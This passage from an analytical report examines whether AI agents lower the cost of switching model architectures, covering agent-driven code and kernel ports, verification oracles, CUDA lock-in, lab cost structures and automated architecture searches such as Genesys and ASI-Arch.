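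*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that its agents often took up the same problems as human papers, and for the same reasons, but proposed the same approaches much less often. In automated research, they used the community's tasks and methods but paired them differently, and even the closest group reached only about half the human figure for pairings. So the agents don't simply repeat what people would do, but their different choices may not be good ones. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers carried out AI and human ideas from start to finish, and ideas that had looked highly novel as proposals failed in practice.

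Running many copies of an AI doesn't add much variety by itself. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that separate sessions that each produced one idea gave a much less varied set. Adding an agent instructed to make each idea bolder reduced variety further, because many of the ideas converged on similar features, particularly scents. A lab that told a thousand agents to be radical about architecture might likewise get many versions of the same proposal. But the study also found that targeted prompting improved variety substantially, especially when a person guided the exploration of the problem. Trammell expects further training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human teams, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

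How labs use agents may matter more than the agents' ideas. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax estimates that its model does 30–50% of the daily work of iterating on its reinforcement learning. In a separate test, M2.7 spent a hundred rounds changing the code and settings of an internal programming tool and raised its score on the company's own evaluations by 30%. Both efforts started from an existing system and had a number to improve. SemiAnalysis notes that the architecture stayed the same from M2 to M2.7. A new attention mechanism came with the next base model, M3. Agents already do best on refinements because those are easy to check, and a lab that rewards quick gains would push them further toward such work.

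None of these experiments had agents judge whether a lab should drop its architecture, and a 7.5% narrower spread of ideas is far from a design freeze. Human researchers are conservative too, for reasons that agents may lack. Someone who has spent ten years becoming an expert on attention loses some of the value of that expertise when attention goes out of use, whereas an agent can start working on the replacement right away.

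### What a leader gains by changing

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than an outsider would, because the innovation replaces profits the monopolist already has. If the incumbent earns 100 a year and a new design would earn 150, the incumbent gains 50 by introducing it, while a newcomer who took the whole market would gain 150. This replacement effect suggests that a leader with secure profits will leave big changes to others.

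Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the incumbent may not be able to keep its current profit of 100. If a rival who gets the new design first will earn 70, and competition will cut the incumbent's profit to 40, then the incumbent earns 150 by moving first and 40 otherwise. It gains 110 from moving first, compared with the rival's 70, so it will spend more on the innovation. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that Arrow's effect, in which the incumbent has less reason to innovate than a rival, can return when nobody can be sure who will succeed and the innovation is big enough to take over the market. A wholly new architecture might be that kind of innovation, while a more efficient form of attention is much less risky.

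With rivals only months behind, a leading lab is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent than to Arrow's, since a rival could soon use a better design that the lab ignores. Labs also replace their own products constantly, as Anthropic did with three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and customers pay for answers, whatever the architecture. If a new design cuts the cost of serving customers by a fifth, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on serving saves $2 billion, while one that spends $1 billion saves $200 million. For changes of this kind, a leader can have more reason to switch than a follower. Arrow's effect could still discourage a leader from giving up its know-how, such as the tuned kernels and recipes that make the old design work better for this lab than for anyone else.

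A 2005 study of British companies by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. They argued that companies that are neck and neck innovate to escape each other, while a company that has fallen behind gains little by catching up in a fiercely competitive market. By this account, the close race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should encourage new designs. But slowing down is also riskier in a close race. If a new design needs six months of work to match the old one, and the lab stops everything else in the meantime, a lab that starts twelve months ahead will still be six months ahead, but one that starts three months ahead will end up three months behind. If AI has sped up everyone's research, being three months behind would mean a larger gap in capability than it does today.

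Few labs would stop all other work to try a new design, though. DeepSeek tried its new residual connections on a much smaller model first, and MiniMax was still working on attention that needs less compute while it sold a model with full attention. A lab can give a trial 10% of its research compute and switch only if the new design does better. A lab with a narrow lead would find that 10% harder to spare, but it could still run the trial, and it has a strong reason to learn whether the design is better before its rivals do.

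A lab with a large lead can easily spare the resources to test a new design, but has less urgent reason to do so. It would still want to switch if its old design stopped improving, so lock-in seems most likely where a lab has no close rival and its agents keep finding gains in its existing design. In 2026, agents may well be finding such gains, but the leading lab does have a close rival.

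## How much cheaper has AI made porting and rewriting?

Much of the work of switching to a new design is rewriting the software that engineers wrote for the old one, such as kernels for one kind of chip or training code for one framework. Specialists used to need weeks or months to rewrite each piece. If AI agents can do that work in days, a lab has one less reason to keep an old design. Since late 2025 several companies and universities have published examples, most of them ports. Nearly all the figures come from the organisations that did the work, which rarely publish the ports they gave up on.

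### Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX

Researchers write a model's code using a software library called a framework. Google built the TensorFlow framework before the transformer existed, and thousands of Google's models still use it. Google now prefers JAX, a newer framework that suits its TPU chips better. The two differ too much for line-by-line translation. For example, a TensorFlow layer keeps track of its own running averages, while JAX code has to pass them in and out. Moving every model by hand would take hundreds of expert engineering years, according to *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

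Their system uses three kinds of agents. The planner finds everything a model depends on, with help from a program that analyses code without running it, and breaks the migration into steps, starting with the parts that don't depend on anything unported. The orchestrator assigns the steps and decides whether to retry any that fail. The coder writes, builds and tests the code, and fixes the errors. The agents also get "playbooks" of instructions, including examples from models that people had already migrated. Two such examples were enough to make a useful playbook for YouTube's models.

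For one YouTube model, an expert took about 16 hours to do the migration by hand and about 2 hours to review and fix the agents' version. For a larger model, the times were 32 hours and 5 hours. Google's headline speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times comes from these two models. On small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because someone still has to read the generated code and the manual job was short to begin with. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, describe cutting several engineer-months of work to a few weeks, but neither timed migration took nearly that long.

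Google can check a port by comparing it with the original. Given the same weights and input, the old layer and the new one should return nearly the same numbers. The old model serves as what software engineers call a test oracle, an independent way of telling whether an output is correct.

Choosing the test input is difficult. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, subtracts the average from its inputs and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow sets ε to 0.001 by default, while Flax, the JAX library Google uses, sets it to 0.00001. If an agent porting a model from TensorFlow to Flax forgets to carry over the old value, the two layers differ by about 0.05% on inputs with a variance of 1, which a tester could easily mistake for rounding error. On inputs with a variance of 0.0001, the new layer's outputs are more than three times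 too large.

Google's system therefore searches for the input that produces the largest error between the two layers. From a starting input, it repeatedly makes the small change that would increase the error fastest. This is gradient ascent, the opposite of the procedure that reduces a neural network's errors during training. If the largest error it finds is tiny, the port is probably faithful. Rogers and Ranganathan call this mathematical verification, which is too strong, because the search can stop where no small change increases the error and miss a larger error elsewhere.

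Checking whole models was harder. Nikolov and colleagues found that copying the weights across and starting both versions in the same state could take as much work as the migration itself. The two frameworks also compute some operations slightly differently, so a small mismatch doesn't always mean a fault. They instead wrote a checklist for each model, with items such as whether it used the right measure of error for each prediction. An AI judge then marked the items without seeing the original code. The full system satisfied about 78% of the items on average across six YouTube models, and 65% and 59% on the two largest. A single agent without the playbooks, planner or orchestrator averaged about 40%.

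Most of the checklist measures whether anything is missing, so a perfect score would not show that the model works. When Google published the paper in March 2026, many of the migrated models had not gone into production, and nobody had counted the subtle errors that might appear there. The speed-up is real for the part Google timed, from old code to a trainable model of equal quality, but it would be smaller if the new models later needed a lot of debugging.

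### Kernels for many chips

Engineers have to write new kernels for each kind of chip. Meta runs more than a thousand advertising models on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. *KernelEvolve*, a report by Meta's engineers, says that tuning a kernel by hand takes two to eight weeks of expert work per platform, and new chip generations arrive every 12 to 18 months. One missing kernel can keep a model off a new chip or force the company to do part of the work on separate servers. In one case, using separate servers raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to at least 97 milliseconds, and the limit was 100.

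In *KernelEvolve* (2025), an agent writes several versions of a kernel, tests them for correctness and speed, and uses the results to write better ones. No public code covers the MTIA chip, so the system looks up the chip's documentation and gives the relevant parts to the model. Meta tested the system on 160 standard operations on three platforms, and all 480 kernels were correct. Meta reports that the work took hours instead of weeks. It also reports that some kernels ran up to 17 times faster than the versions from PyTorch, a widely used framework, though an expert's own tuned kernel would be a harder comparison.

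One expert would need between 18 and 74 years to write 480 kernels at two to eight weeks each. Meta would never have paid for most of that work, so some of these kernels would otherwise not exist. Cheap labour therefore shortens existing projects and also makes it worth supporting chips that a company would have ignored.

*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) reports that models write correct kernels for most simple test problems in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, but that their accuracy falls sharply on chips whose design and programming language they have rarely seen. Chun built a system of AI agents for one such chip, made by the Korean company FuriosaAI. The agents first learned about the chip by summarising its documentation, running tiny programs to measure how it behaved, and writing down rules they inferred from what its compiler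 would accept. After 12 days, three kernels for a model with 12 billion parameters ran 9.3 times as fast as the official versions.

Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that models do badly on unfamiliar chips without help. But their system, Autocomp, produced kernels up to 17 times faster than expert-written ones on Amazon's Trainium chips. Hong and colleagues think immature software is a key reason such chips haven't displaced Nvidia's, so better kernels could change which chips labs are willing to use.

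### A weekend on AMD's chips

The best-known port is Anthropic's, which Tom Brown, the company's co-founder and chief compute officer, described in July at AMD's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). AMD had lent Anthropic a rack of its MI355 chips to evaluate, and Brown expected that getting it to work would be "a big process". One engineer connected the rack to Claude, asked it to get the machine working and left it running over the weekend. The resulting graph showed the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the chips climbing throughout. Retellings, including *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), often credit Brown with doing this himself.

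Brown gave no performance figures, and spoke at a supplier's product launch in the week that AMD announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic. More detail came in November. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that the work fell from as much as 12 months to about three days, and that the model wrote almost all the kernels by itself. The three days covered prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input before it writes anything, for one model. If the 12 months covers everything needed to serve models on a new chip, the two figures describe different amounts of work.

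Anthropic will also have to do much of this again. It has agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's next-generation chips, which Shan and colleagues note have a completely different instruction set and so need different kernels. If porting takes days or even weeks rather than a year, it becomes a routine part of buying new chips instead of a strong reason to stay with the old ones.

### When nothing exists to compare with

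Stuart Sul and Chris Ré, of Stanford's Hazy Research group, write megakernels, which run many of a model's operations as one large program on the chip instead of launching a separate kernel for each. For their first megakernels, they built a layer of reusable code to hide the complexity, and still spent a couple of months fixing timing faults. *Retire the Abstractions* describes how they dropped that layer for a later megakernel and had agents write code directly for the chip. They still had to tell the agents which instructions to use and how to divide up the work, and they give no figures for the time saved.

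Sul and Ré kept the oracle, the means of checking that the new code was correct. It consisted of reference implementations, limits on numerical error and their own sense of what the program's timing chart should look like. Without it, they would have had code that ran and no way to know whether it was right. They would keep the old layer where nobody knows what the oracle is. They also see a drawback in dropping shared code. If ten teams use one library, they all test the same basic operations, and a fault that one team finds is fixed for everyone. If each team writes custom code, each has its own faults to find. So easier rewriting can mean more checking, and someone has to write the tests and check those too.

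Agents can write all the software for a new chip if the models it will run already exist elsewhere. *EdgeALM* (2026) describes a custom chip for audio models. Working from a description of the hardware, an agent wrote all the software needed to run the models on it. The agent checked its code's syntax and instructions, compared the outputs with the models' known outputs, and then ran complete models on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. It could test each revision quickly because software changes didn't require rebuilding the FPGA's circuits.

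The design of the chip itself is harder to check because there is no earlier version to match. Architect Labs, a startup, reports in *Redwood* (2026) that an AI system designed a small, low-power chip for running models in under two weeks. Two human architects wrote a specification, and the system produced everything below it, including the circuit design, tests, firmware and kernels. When the architects changed the specification, the system could recheck the design and have it running on hardware again within 48 hours.

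Every block of the design reached 95% coverage, which measures how much of a design the tests exercise. A test can exercise a circuit without checking that it behaves correctly. The same system also wrote the circuits and many of the tests, so if it misread the specification, both could contain the same mistake. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". A version of the chip runs Llama and Qwen models on an FPGA, but the claim that the chip does 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer compares a projection for manufactured silicon with a measurement of the Nvidia machine.

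Architect Labs' chip is low-power and nobody has manufactured it, so it is a big extrapolation to assume that Architect Labs would work as quickly on large chips. If it did, labs could order hardware to suit a new kind of model, which would weaken the hardware lottery, though a factory would still need time to make the chips.

The cases differ a good deal in how much their checks can catch.

| Case | What the agents' work had to match | What the check can miss |
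|---|---|---|
| Google, YouTube layers | The old layer, on the worst input found | Parts of the model that the agents left out |
| Meta, kernels | Tests of correctness and numerical accuracy | Faults on inputs outside the tests |
| Hazy Research, megakernel | Reference implementations, within an error limit | Small errors that build up over many steps |
| *EdgeALM*, software for a new chip | Known model outputs, then complete runs | Faults on other prompts |
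| Architect Labs, new chip | A specification by two people | Mistakes in the specification |

### Making new checks cheap

AI can also help build oracles. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tries, and even an 8-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. A formal proof covers every input, but writing one for real software used to take experts years.

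In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in proofs about software, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning these existing tests into proofs, during which Claude found long-standing bugs. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of about 1.5 million per library, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

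Nobody has to read those lines, because a proof checker, a small program that experts have verified, accepts a proof only if every step follows. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. He expects the difficulty to move to writing the right specification, which is the statement to prove.

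EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs, given inputs under 64 megabytes, exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds in a modelled environment with a particular type of processor and a version of Linux. A kernel that always returned zeros could pass a proof of that kind. A proof about a port would instead have to use the old program as the specification and show that the new one gives the same output or, for kernels that round their numbers, that the difference stays below some limit.

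One person can now attempt something similar for an entire system. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents on evenings and weekends, went from an empty folder to a chip design submitted for manufacture in five weeks. The author states how thoroughly each layer is verified and notes that earlier verified systems took expert teams years. The project is weaker evidence about large systems, because the chip went onto a shared manufacturing run and was probably far simpler than the ones labs use.

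Proofs can't settle whether a new architecture will make a better model, because nobody can write that down as a theorem.

### Is Nvidia's software still a barrier?

CUDA is the best-known example of software that keeps AI labs on one company's chips. Nvidia has built it over two decades, and it includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, debugging tools and software that lets thousands of chips train one model together. Companies have written millions of lines of their own code on top of it. 凤凰网's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, notes that internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to adoption of Amazon's own AI chips.

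Some in the industry think agents are removing the obstacle. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, claims that his company used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip designer D-Matrix in about 10 hours. His account is little evidence of how well the software works for customers, but KernelEvolve and Anthropic's port also suggest that agents are making porting easier.

The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports several objections. Bing Xu, who sold an earlier chip-software startup to Nvidia, said that agents can write a lot of code quickly but "verification is the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner, whose company Modular makes AI software that runs on different chips, called the excitement "very overblown". He argues that writing code is a small part of the job compared with tuning it for production, and that agents have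 few public examples of chip software to learn from. Most people in this debate sell something that depends on the answer, including Lattner, whose company belongs to the chip maker Qualcomm.

Lattner's point about examples is right, as Chun's results on the FuriosaAI chip show, but the problem looks temporary. Agents with documentation and a chip to experiment on made up the difference in 12 days. Xu's point is harder to answer. Shan and colleagues report that AMD had been trying to match Nvidia on the automated tests that stop faulty changes from entering vLLM, a popular program for serving models. In July those tests had got worse, partly because AMD didn't have enough stable machines to run them on. Without those tests, nobody can safely accept the code that agents write for AMD's chips.

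Nvidia also uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely, so whether rivals catch up depends on how much of CUDA they have to match. Suppose CUDA has 1,000 useful features and a rival has 400. If Nvidia adds 200 a year and the rival adds 100, the rival falls further behind, and if agents make both companies ten times faster, the gap grows ten times faster. But a lab that wants to run one model on the rival's chips might need only 50 features, and agents can write those in a few days whatever Nvidia does. Anthropic, for example, needed only kernels for its own models. So CUDA could remain the best choice for most programmers while the few labs that buy the most chips come to depend on it less.

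### How this fits with a 25% success rate

OpenAI found that its agents, working without help, completed only 25% of the inference and serving tasks they were given, which seems to conflict with these successes. This is partly because OpenAI's rate includes failures, while companies choose successes for their case studies. The published systems also had more support than an agent gets on an ordinary assignment. Google's had a planner and playbooks, and Meta's had a store of chip documentation.

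With an oracle, a lab can also use an agent that succeeds only 25% of the time, by running it ten times overnight and keeping an attempt that passes the automatic test. If the attempts were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are less independent, since an agent that misunderstands a chip will probably misunderstand it the same way each time. KernelEvolve's search could also discard its failures, so its 480 correct kernels out of 480 don't mean that the underlying model writes a correct kernel at every attempt.

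OpenAI's figure is probably the better guide for typical serving work. A lab can expect the large speed-ups when the job has a clear reference and is big enough to justify setting up the tests.

### Serving a model and training one

Most of this evidence is about inference, where dependence on CUDA is weakest. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean chip company, says CUDA "is no longer a factor" there. A finished model is a good reference for checking a port because its weights don't change. Engineers can run the same prompts on the old and new chips and compare the answers, which usually reveals a fault within minutes.

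Training across thousands of chips gives engineers a much weaker reference for checking a port. Two correct runs don't produce identical models, because chips may add numbers in a different order and the small rounding differences grow over time. Engineers can compare how quickly each run's errors fall, but a bug in the port might take weeks to affect that rate, and the only full comparison is another training run of the same size. Some faults also appear only at scale. If a chip fails on average once every five years, a test on eight chips would have a failure about every 230 days, while a run on 10,000 chips would have five or six a day. Engineers would therefore learn almost nothing from the small test about whether the new software recovers properly.

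Agents can port training code at a moderate scale, as they did for Google's YouTube models and Meta's advertising models. No published case shows agents moving a frontier language model's training to a new kind of chip. Even inference gets harder across many machines. Shan and colleagues found that AMD had matched none of Nvidia's nightly tests for serving models through its own network cards on Kubernetes, the system that most companies use to manage such services.

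### Who gains from cheaper ports?

Cheaper porting helps leading labs by letting them buy chips from more suppliers. In AMD's announcement of the two-gigawatt deal, Anthropic says it plans to use the chips for both training and serving Claude, and that varied hardware lets it match each job to the right chip. By July, OpenAI had been running its own models on AMD's newest racks for three months, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. If research compute limits progress, cheaper porting could help a leader more by making chips easier to get than by saving engineers' time.

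Followers can do the same, and the labour saved is a larger share of a small lab's capacity. A port that needs 100 engineer-months would take a lab of 50 engineers two months and a lab of 1,000 about three days. Cutting the work tenfold would save the small lab almost two months and the large one a few days. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that coding agents and TileLang, the company's own programming language, have made AI software easier to develop.

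Followers also get much of the leaders' work for free. Google and Meta have published how their systems work, and sometimes a leader publishes the finished code. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that in just under four weeks Claude had made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times faster on average. Anthropic released all the improved code. Chip makers that trail Nvidia benefit too. AMD will use Claude to speed up development of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, and any lab with AMD chips can use the result.

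A leader with better agents will finish its ports sooner, but the hardware limits how fast the ported code can run. Each of Chun's kernels took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights from memory, so even a perfect agent couldn't make them more than 25% faster on that chip. Once everyone's code is close to what the hardware allows, there is little left to gain, so a lead in porting can't compound the way a lead in inventing new methods might.

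Cheaper ports could also encourage redesigns indirectly. Google wants to free its engineers from migrations so that they can improve its model architectures. A new architecture also needs new kernels, and it is easy to make an oracle for these. A researcher can write a slow, simple version of a new attention method in a few dozen lines, and agents can write a fast one and check it against the slow one. Labs would no longer have to reject a promising design because nobody had time to write its kernels, but they would still have to train a model to find out whether the design is better.

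## What does a redesign still cost when labour is cheap?

Rewriting the software is only part of the cost of a redesign. For example, a lab that wants to replace the attention method in its next flagship model faces a switching cost with six parts.

| Part of the cost | What it pays for | Does cheap AI labour reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Writing kernels, training code and data pipelines | Yes |
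| Test compute | Training small and medium-sized models to compare designs | Only if agents waste fewer runs |
| Retraining | The full-size run that produces the new model | Hardly |
| Lost tuning know-how | Finding new settings to replace those that suited only the old design | Partly, because the search also needs runs |
| Renewed evaluation | Testing the new model's abilities, faults and safety | Partly |
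| Calendar time | Waiting for runs that have to follow one another | Only the time spent coding |

If labour is a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else costs what it did before, the fraction of the old cost that remains is

(1 − s) + s/k

Suppose labour becomes eight times cheaper, which is about the best speed-up Google measured when it moved YouTube's models to JAX. A port whose cost is 90% labour would then cost 0.10 + 0.90/8, or about 21% of what it used to. A redesign whose cost is 40% labour would cost 0.60 + 0.40/8, or 65% of what it used to. Even if labour were free, the redesign would cost 60% of the original amount.

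If both projects used to cost 100, the port is now worth doing for any gain above 21, but the redesign only for a gain above 65. Some redesigns have become worthwhile, but far fewer redesigns than ports. The formula leaves out delay, which is hard to price, and k has to account for the chips that the agents run on.

### How much of the cost is labour?

The 90% and 40% are illustrations, and no lab has published the real shares for a redesign. Company accounts give a rough idea, because some of them separate chips from staff. Epoch AI collected figures for MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) from their January 2026 stock market listing documents. For Anthropic, it used press reports of the company's projections, which don't separate staff from other costs. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably for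 computing.

| Company and period | Research compute | Labour | Labour's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Under $2.9 billion | Under 41% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | At least $10.59 billion | Under $8.59 billion | Under 45% |

The first two shares are probably too high as well, because they include staff who do no research. Older estimates are similar. In 2024 Epoch AI put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* draws on audited accounts. It puts OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024 at $7.81 billion. Epoch AI had estimated that about $5 billion of that year's spending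 was for compute, which would leave at most 36% of the total for labour.

So 40% is a fairly generous guess for labour's share of a redesign's cost. If the share were 25%, as at MiniMax, making labour eight times cheaper would still leave 78% of the old cost. These labour shares are averages over everything a lab's researchers do, including routine software work that needs few chips, so the share for a new architecture could well be lower.

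### What training costs, in money and months

The cost people usually have in mind is the final training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive run up to each date. These rose from less than a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's run. The estimates count energy and a share of the hardware's price, and they are quite uncertain.

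A leading lab can afford a $500 million run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the run would be about 5% of one quarter's spending. If a lab was about to train a new base model anyway, it would have paid for a run of the old design, so the retraining is an extra cost only if the new design fails.

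Experiments cost more than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released, allowing three months between spending and release. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

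Much of the cost of a new design therefore comes from finding out what works. The old design's settings come from experiments that the lab has already paid for, and a new design needs its own experiments. Followers can copy some of the answers, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend proportionally more on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

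Extra time is harder to get than extra compute. In a sample of 38 models, Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that the trend will reach this limit around May 2027, with a likely range of August 2025 to September 2029.

There is a limit because a lab that waits can use better chips and methods. Suppose a lab needs a model by a fixed date, T years away, and the useful work it gets from a day of training grows at a rate g. If it waits t years before it starts, the run does work in proportion to

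e^(gt) × (T − t)

This is largest when the run, T − t, lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI's central estimates are that training methods improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. If automated research made methods improve tenfold a year, the longest sensible run would fall to about 4.6 months. Labs would then start new runs more often and could change the design each time.

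A lab also has to test a design before committing to a final run. If a small test takes a day, a medium one a week, a large one a month and the final run three months, the sequence takes more than four months even if agents write all the code instantly. A lab can test a hundred designs side by side at the smallest size, but it can't shorten the sequence for any one design without taking a risk on an untested step. Four months is longer than the seven or eight weeks that separated Google from Anthropic this autumn.

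### Why a new architecture is hard to check

Agents can check a lot about a new architecture without much compute. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) built an automatic checker that tests whether the code runs, whether training would adjust every parameter, and whether the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. For the last test, a program changes the later part of a text and looks for changes in how the model represents the earlier part. If there are any, the model is using later tokens, so a low error rate doesn't show that it predicts well.

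These checks show that a design is valid, but not that it is good. The original model can serve as the test oracle for a port, which should give the same outputs, but not for a new architecture, which is supposed to give different and better ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that the only way to measure quality is to pretrain a model from scratch and run benchmarks, which is slow, expensive and open to gaming. Sul and Ré would keep their hand-built code in this kind of case.

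Testing a redesign on small models takes less compute, but the result may not hold for large ones. A model's error tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, at a rate that can differ between designs. Suppose the old design's error is C^(−0.10), where C is compute as a multiple of a small test run, and the new design's is 0.95 × C^(−0.09). In the small test, where C is 1, the new design has 5% less error. But its error falls more slowly, so the two designs are level when C^0.01 = 1/0.95, at about 170 times the compute, and the old design is better beyond that. To predict this from smaller runs, a researcher has to measure a difference of 0.01 between the two exponents, which takes several runs at well-separated sizes.

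MiniMax's hybrid attention had a similar problem, with weaknesses that showed up at larger scale. Small models do so poorly on some skills that testing them can't show whether a design harms those skills.

### What agents have found so far

Since 2025 several groups have had agents search for better architectures. Cheng and colleagues built Genesys, in which agents drew on a library of 297 papers, proposed a change to one existing design or a mixture of two, and wrote the code, while other agents reviewed the proposals. Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with fewer designs at each larger size. The best beat comparable transformers and Mamba2, a human design that keeps a running summary of the text, on six of nine benchmarks.

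Every Genesys design was a block that fits into the usual stack of identical blocks. The agents could change anything inside the block but not the stack, which human designers have also left unchanged since 2017.

ASI-Arch, built by Xu and colleagues, scaled up to larger models. It searched for better forms of linear attention, a family of methods whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. One agent proposed and coded a design, another trained and tested it, and a third analysed the results for the next round. The baseline was DeltaNet, an existing linear attention method.

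ASI-Arch trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The researchers scaled about 150 of these up to 340 million parameters, and 105 of those beat the best existing designs. They then trained the top five at 1.3 billion parameters on fifteen times as much text. All five still beat DeltaNet on the average of 14 accuracy tests, by between 0.07 and 0.97 percentage points. Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, a larger margin than one of the five achieved.

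The gains therefore persisted when model size increased 65-fold, but they were small, averaging 0.77 points on the tests the search had used and 0.29 on six tests it hadn't. The smallest overall gain is within the noise. Scores on one of the 14 tests move in steps of 0.83 points, which suggests it has only 120 questions, and one more correct answer there would raise the overall average by 0.06.

The baseline, DeltaNet, is a linear method, and the experiment didn't compare the new designs with the full or sparse attention that leading models use. The tested models were also far smaller than frontier models, at 1.3 billion parameters. Kimi K2 used 25 times as many for each token in 2025, and its successor is larger.

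The ASI-Arch project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $30,000 to $60,000 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume ($1.50 to $3 an hour). AI labour has made it cheap to find promising small designs, and the number that ASI-Arch found grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. Testing those designs at large scale is still the expensive part, and no published search has included such a test.

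Other searches were better at improving what existed than at replacing it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model improved its designs quickly, then stalled. The researchers had it turn its best design into a frame with interchangeable slots, and a conventional search program tried different combinations of parts in those slots. This produced further gains, mostly from changes to the architecture rather than the training settings. So the language model was good at proposing a design but poor at systematically testing how its parts worked together. Some weaker models couldn't make a usable frame at all.

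In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents each worked on one part of a training recipe, under limits on model size or training time, and shared their measurements. They found improvements by combining and transferring known techniques. The researchers say that nothing the agents proposed was as structurally new as the original transformer, which is a very high bar.

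In *Athanor* (2026), four agents trained a base model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series to the level of Alibaba's instruction-following version, mostly by chaining known methods. The agents shared ideas and partly trained models within hours, and every new best result after hour 21 combined training by several of them. But all four had settled on the same public set of reasoning examples within the first hour. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, and dropped them. They rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct.

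The four agents got these gains without a new architecture, which is consistent with the lock-in prediction. The architecture searches show that agents can also look for replacements, but so far they have looked in small models and mostly for parts that fit the existing architecture.

### Chips always have another use

Test machines can be scarce even when labour is plentiful, as at AMD. Its engineers are adapting software for running models to AMD's chips, with Nvidia's versions as a reference. Shan and colleagues report that each engineer working on software that spreads a model across several servers used to need a couple of servers for testing. Now each can run dozens of agents, which can start dozens more, and every agent needs chips to test its code. An engineer with 24 agents that each need two servers would need 48 servers.

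AMD was adding 2,000 chips for this work in July and planned 6,000 more later in the year. Shan and colleagues think this won't be enough, and that Nvidia's developers have more than ten times as many. They suggest that some of the tests could run on a simulator instead.

The AMD case shows that a shortage of test compute can delay even a port. It is weaker evidence about redesigns, because nobody at AMD was trying to change a model's architecture, and the shortage resulted partly from management's decision to move machines from one of the software teams to use elsewhere. Work that needed only one server had enough chips. But a redesign needs far more test compute than a port, so a lab with many agents and few spare chips would probably run short sooner.

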